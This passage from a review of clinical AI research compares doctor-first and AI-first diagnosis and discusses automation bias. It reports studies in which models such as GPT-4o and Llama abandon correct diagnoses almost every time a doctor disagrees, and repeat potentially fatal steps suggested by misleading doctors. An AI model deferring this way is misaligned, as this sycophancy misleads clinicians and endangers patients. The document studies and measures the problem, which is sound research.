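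Some of the gain came from o1-mini being better at the exam, since it also raised accuracy with ordinary patients, who held no false belief. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was 9.7 points with the mistaken patient and 8.2 with the ordinary one, so only 1.5 points could reflect better resistance to the false belief. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was 24.2 points, so o1-mini did resist the false belief much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

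But a change of model could also explain that resistance. In both set-ups, a model read the whole conversation and picked a letter, and only the model differed. The second model saw everything the patient believed and everything the first model had replied, so it was not independent in the sense of working from the findings alone.

The best evidence on separating the two jobs comes from a run in which o1-mini both questioned the patient and made the diagnosis. It scored 87.2% with the ordinary patient and 85.1% with the mistaken one, a loss of only 2.1 points. When it diagnosed from another model's conversation with the mistaken patient, it scored between 63.7% and 75.5%, which is 10 to 21 points lower than when it questioned that patient itself. Poorer questioning explains part of this drop, because o1-mini also lost 2 to 9 points when it read other models' conversations with ordinary patients.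 Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforced the patient's story while taking the history, and that the second model then had to work from that history.

A fairer test of independence would give the second reader only a list of findings, without the patient's theory or the first model's comments. Giving the same list to a fresh copy of the first model would show how much of any improvement came from the list and how much from a better reader.

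All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can hold the conversation and reason about the diagnosis themselves. The simulated patient was also unusually stubborn, and the belief was always wrong.

### When the model sees the doctor's diagnosis

Newer models can still repeat a doctor's mistake. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 21 settings on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model produced one differential diagnosis from the case alone and another with a doctor's reasoning attached. The doctor's list either included or omitted the right diagnosis, and the researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis.

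A misleading list lowered the rate at which models included the right diagnosis by 5.4 points on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. An expert's list raised the rate by 20.4 points, though a model could achieve much of that gain by copying the list. Unlike the exam questions with planted wrong answers, this test shows how much benefit would be lost if a model ignored doctors.

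In a second test, a doctor argued with the model about its chosen diagnosis.

| Model | Moved from wrong to right when the doctor was right | Moved from right to wrong when the doctor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

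GPT-4o and Llama agree with nearly everyone who argues with them, so their agreement is almost no evidence that a diagnosis is right. Reasoning made GPT-5 harder to persuade, whether the proposed answer was right or wrong. That protects its independence, but a doctor who is right will usually fail to convince it.

A statement of doubt worked better than the researchers' other prompts. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when given a misleading list. It recovered those points when the doctor's input began with a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", and it kept the benefit of an expert's list. However, the doctor has to voice the doubt, and an overconfident doctor may not think to do so.

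The misleading doctors also proposed harmful next steps, which the models often repeated. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps from expert doctors. It was much less effective for GPT-4o, which still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps.

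For models that conform this easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's differential before telling it what the doctor thinks.

### A trial of both working orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared consulting a model before and after making a diagnosis. They had 70 American doctors work through up to six written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors in the AI-first group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. Those in the doctor-first group wrote down their answers, pasted them into the system along with the case, and could revise them after reading the response. In both groups, the system could then set the two analyses side by side and comment on where they differed.

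Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they assessed the case before the model did, and 85% when the model went first. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Scores for weighing the evidence for and against each diagnosis did not differ between the two orders.

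The model's diagnoses moved towards the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor went first and 3% where the AI went first. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, and it compares different doctors. Lopez and colleagues confirmed the effect with GPT-4o on data from the same trial. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 8.3% of simulations without the doctor's input and 79.4% with it.

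The model did not necessarily become less accurate when it agreed more with the doctors, since many of their diagnoses were reasonable. Everett and colleagues scored the model's unaided answers only in the AI-first group, so their trial cannot show whether its accuracy fell.

The result favours AI-first for the final diagnosis and next steps, but the reason may have little to do with independence. The model alone averaged 87%, more than the doctors in either group, so anything that led doctors to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Showing the model's response first could do harm if the model is often wrong. Even in the doctor-first group, reading the response lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52.

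### When the doctor sees the model's diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

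The doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The effect on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large, because the advice on the other three cases had no errors. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap reflects the missed benefit of sound advice rather than harm from the errors.

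*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

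To tell automation bias from a shared error, a researcher needs to know what the doctor would have said without the machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, collected such a baseline. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an image-recognition system, which was not a language model. The experts' final estimates fitted a weighted average of roughly

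0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Rosbach and colleagues call the second weight anchoring. The AI influenced the experts, but a weight of 0.44 is not excessive in itself, because averaging two equally good and independent estimates would give each a weight of about half. The experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though less than when it was better, and this is stronger evidence of bias.

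On average, the experts' estimates became more accurate with AI. But in 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% tumour cell threshold, which one kind of DNA test requires, to agree with the AI. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of those assessments and corrected a wrong one in the other 29. Some of the 38 may be ordinary variation, since experts don't always give the same estimate two weeks later, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

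Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, which raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points on average instead of 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The experts always had the AI's estimate on screen in the second round, so the study did not compare different orders of working. It gives some support to recording one's own estimate first when the outcome is a yes-or-no judgement near a threshold.

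Harm of this kind may be rarer in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could not reliably identify, from specialists' notes, which specialists had received an AI assessment before the visit. The specialists therefore probably did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the classifier could have missed a few changed diagnoses among many routine notes.

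### Committing separately

When the doctor and the model answer in turn, only the one that goes first is sure to give an opinion free of the other's influence. A system could keep both opinions independent by having the doctor record a diagnosis and withholding it from the model until the model has answered from the findings alone. Everett and colleagues did not test this, since their doctor-first group gave its answers to the model.

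A simulation with 13 Spanish family doctors gives an idea of what such a comparison would catch. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an assistant built on GPT-4o that listened to 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations its suggestions appeared on the doctor's screen, and in the others it ran without the doctor seeing them. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

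Overall, visible suggestions raised the share of consultations in which doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestion visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) with it hidden. Most of the matches in the first group could therefore be errors the doctors would have made without seeing the suggestion, rather than automation bias, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

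When the doctor could not see the assistant's suggestions, the two disagreed in 60% of the cases where the assistant was wrong, so comparing their answers afterwards would have flagged those cases. When the suggestions were visible, the share fell to 43%. In the simulation, showing suggestions during the consultation was better for improving the doctor's list of diagnoses, but withholding them until the doctor has committed to a list may be better for detecting the assistant's errors. Even when the assistant ran unseen, it was not fully independent of the doctor, because its input included the doctor's questions.

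A disagreement doesn't reveal who is right, but it gives the doctor two named diagnoses to test against each other.
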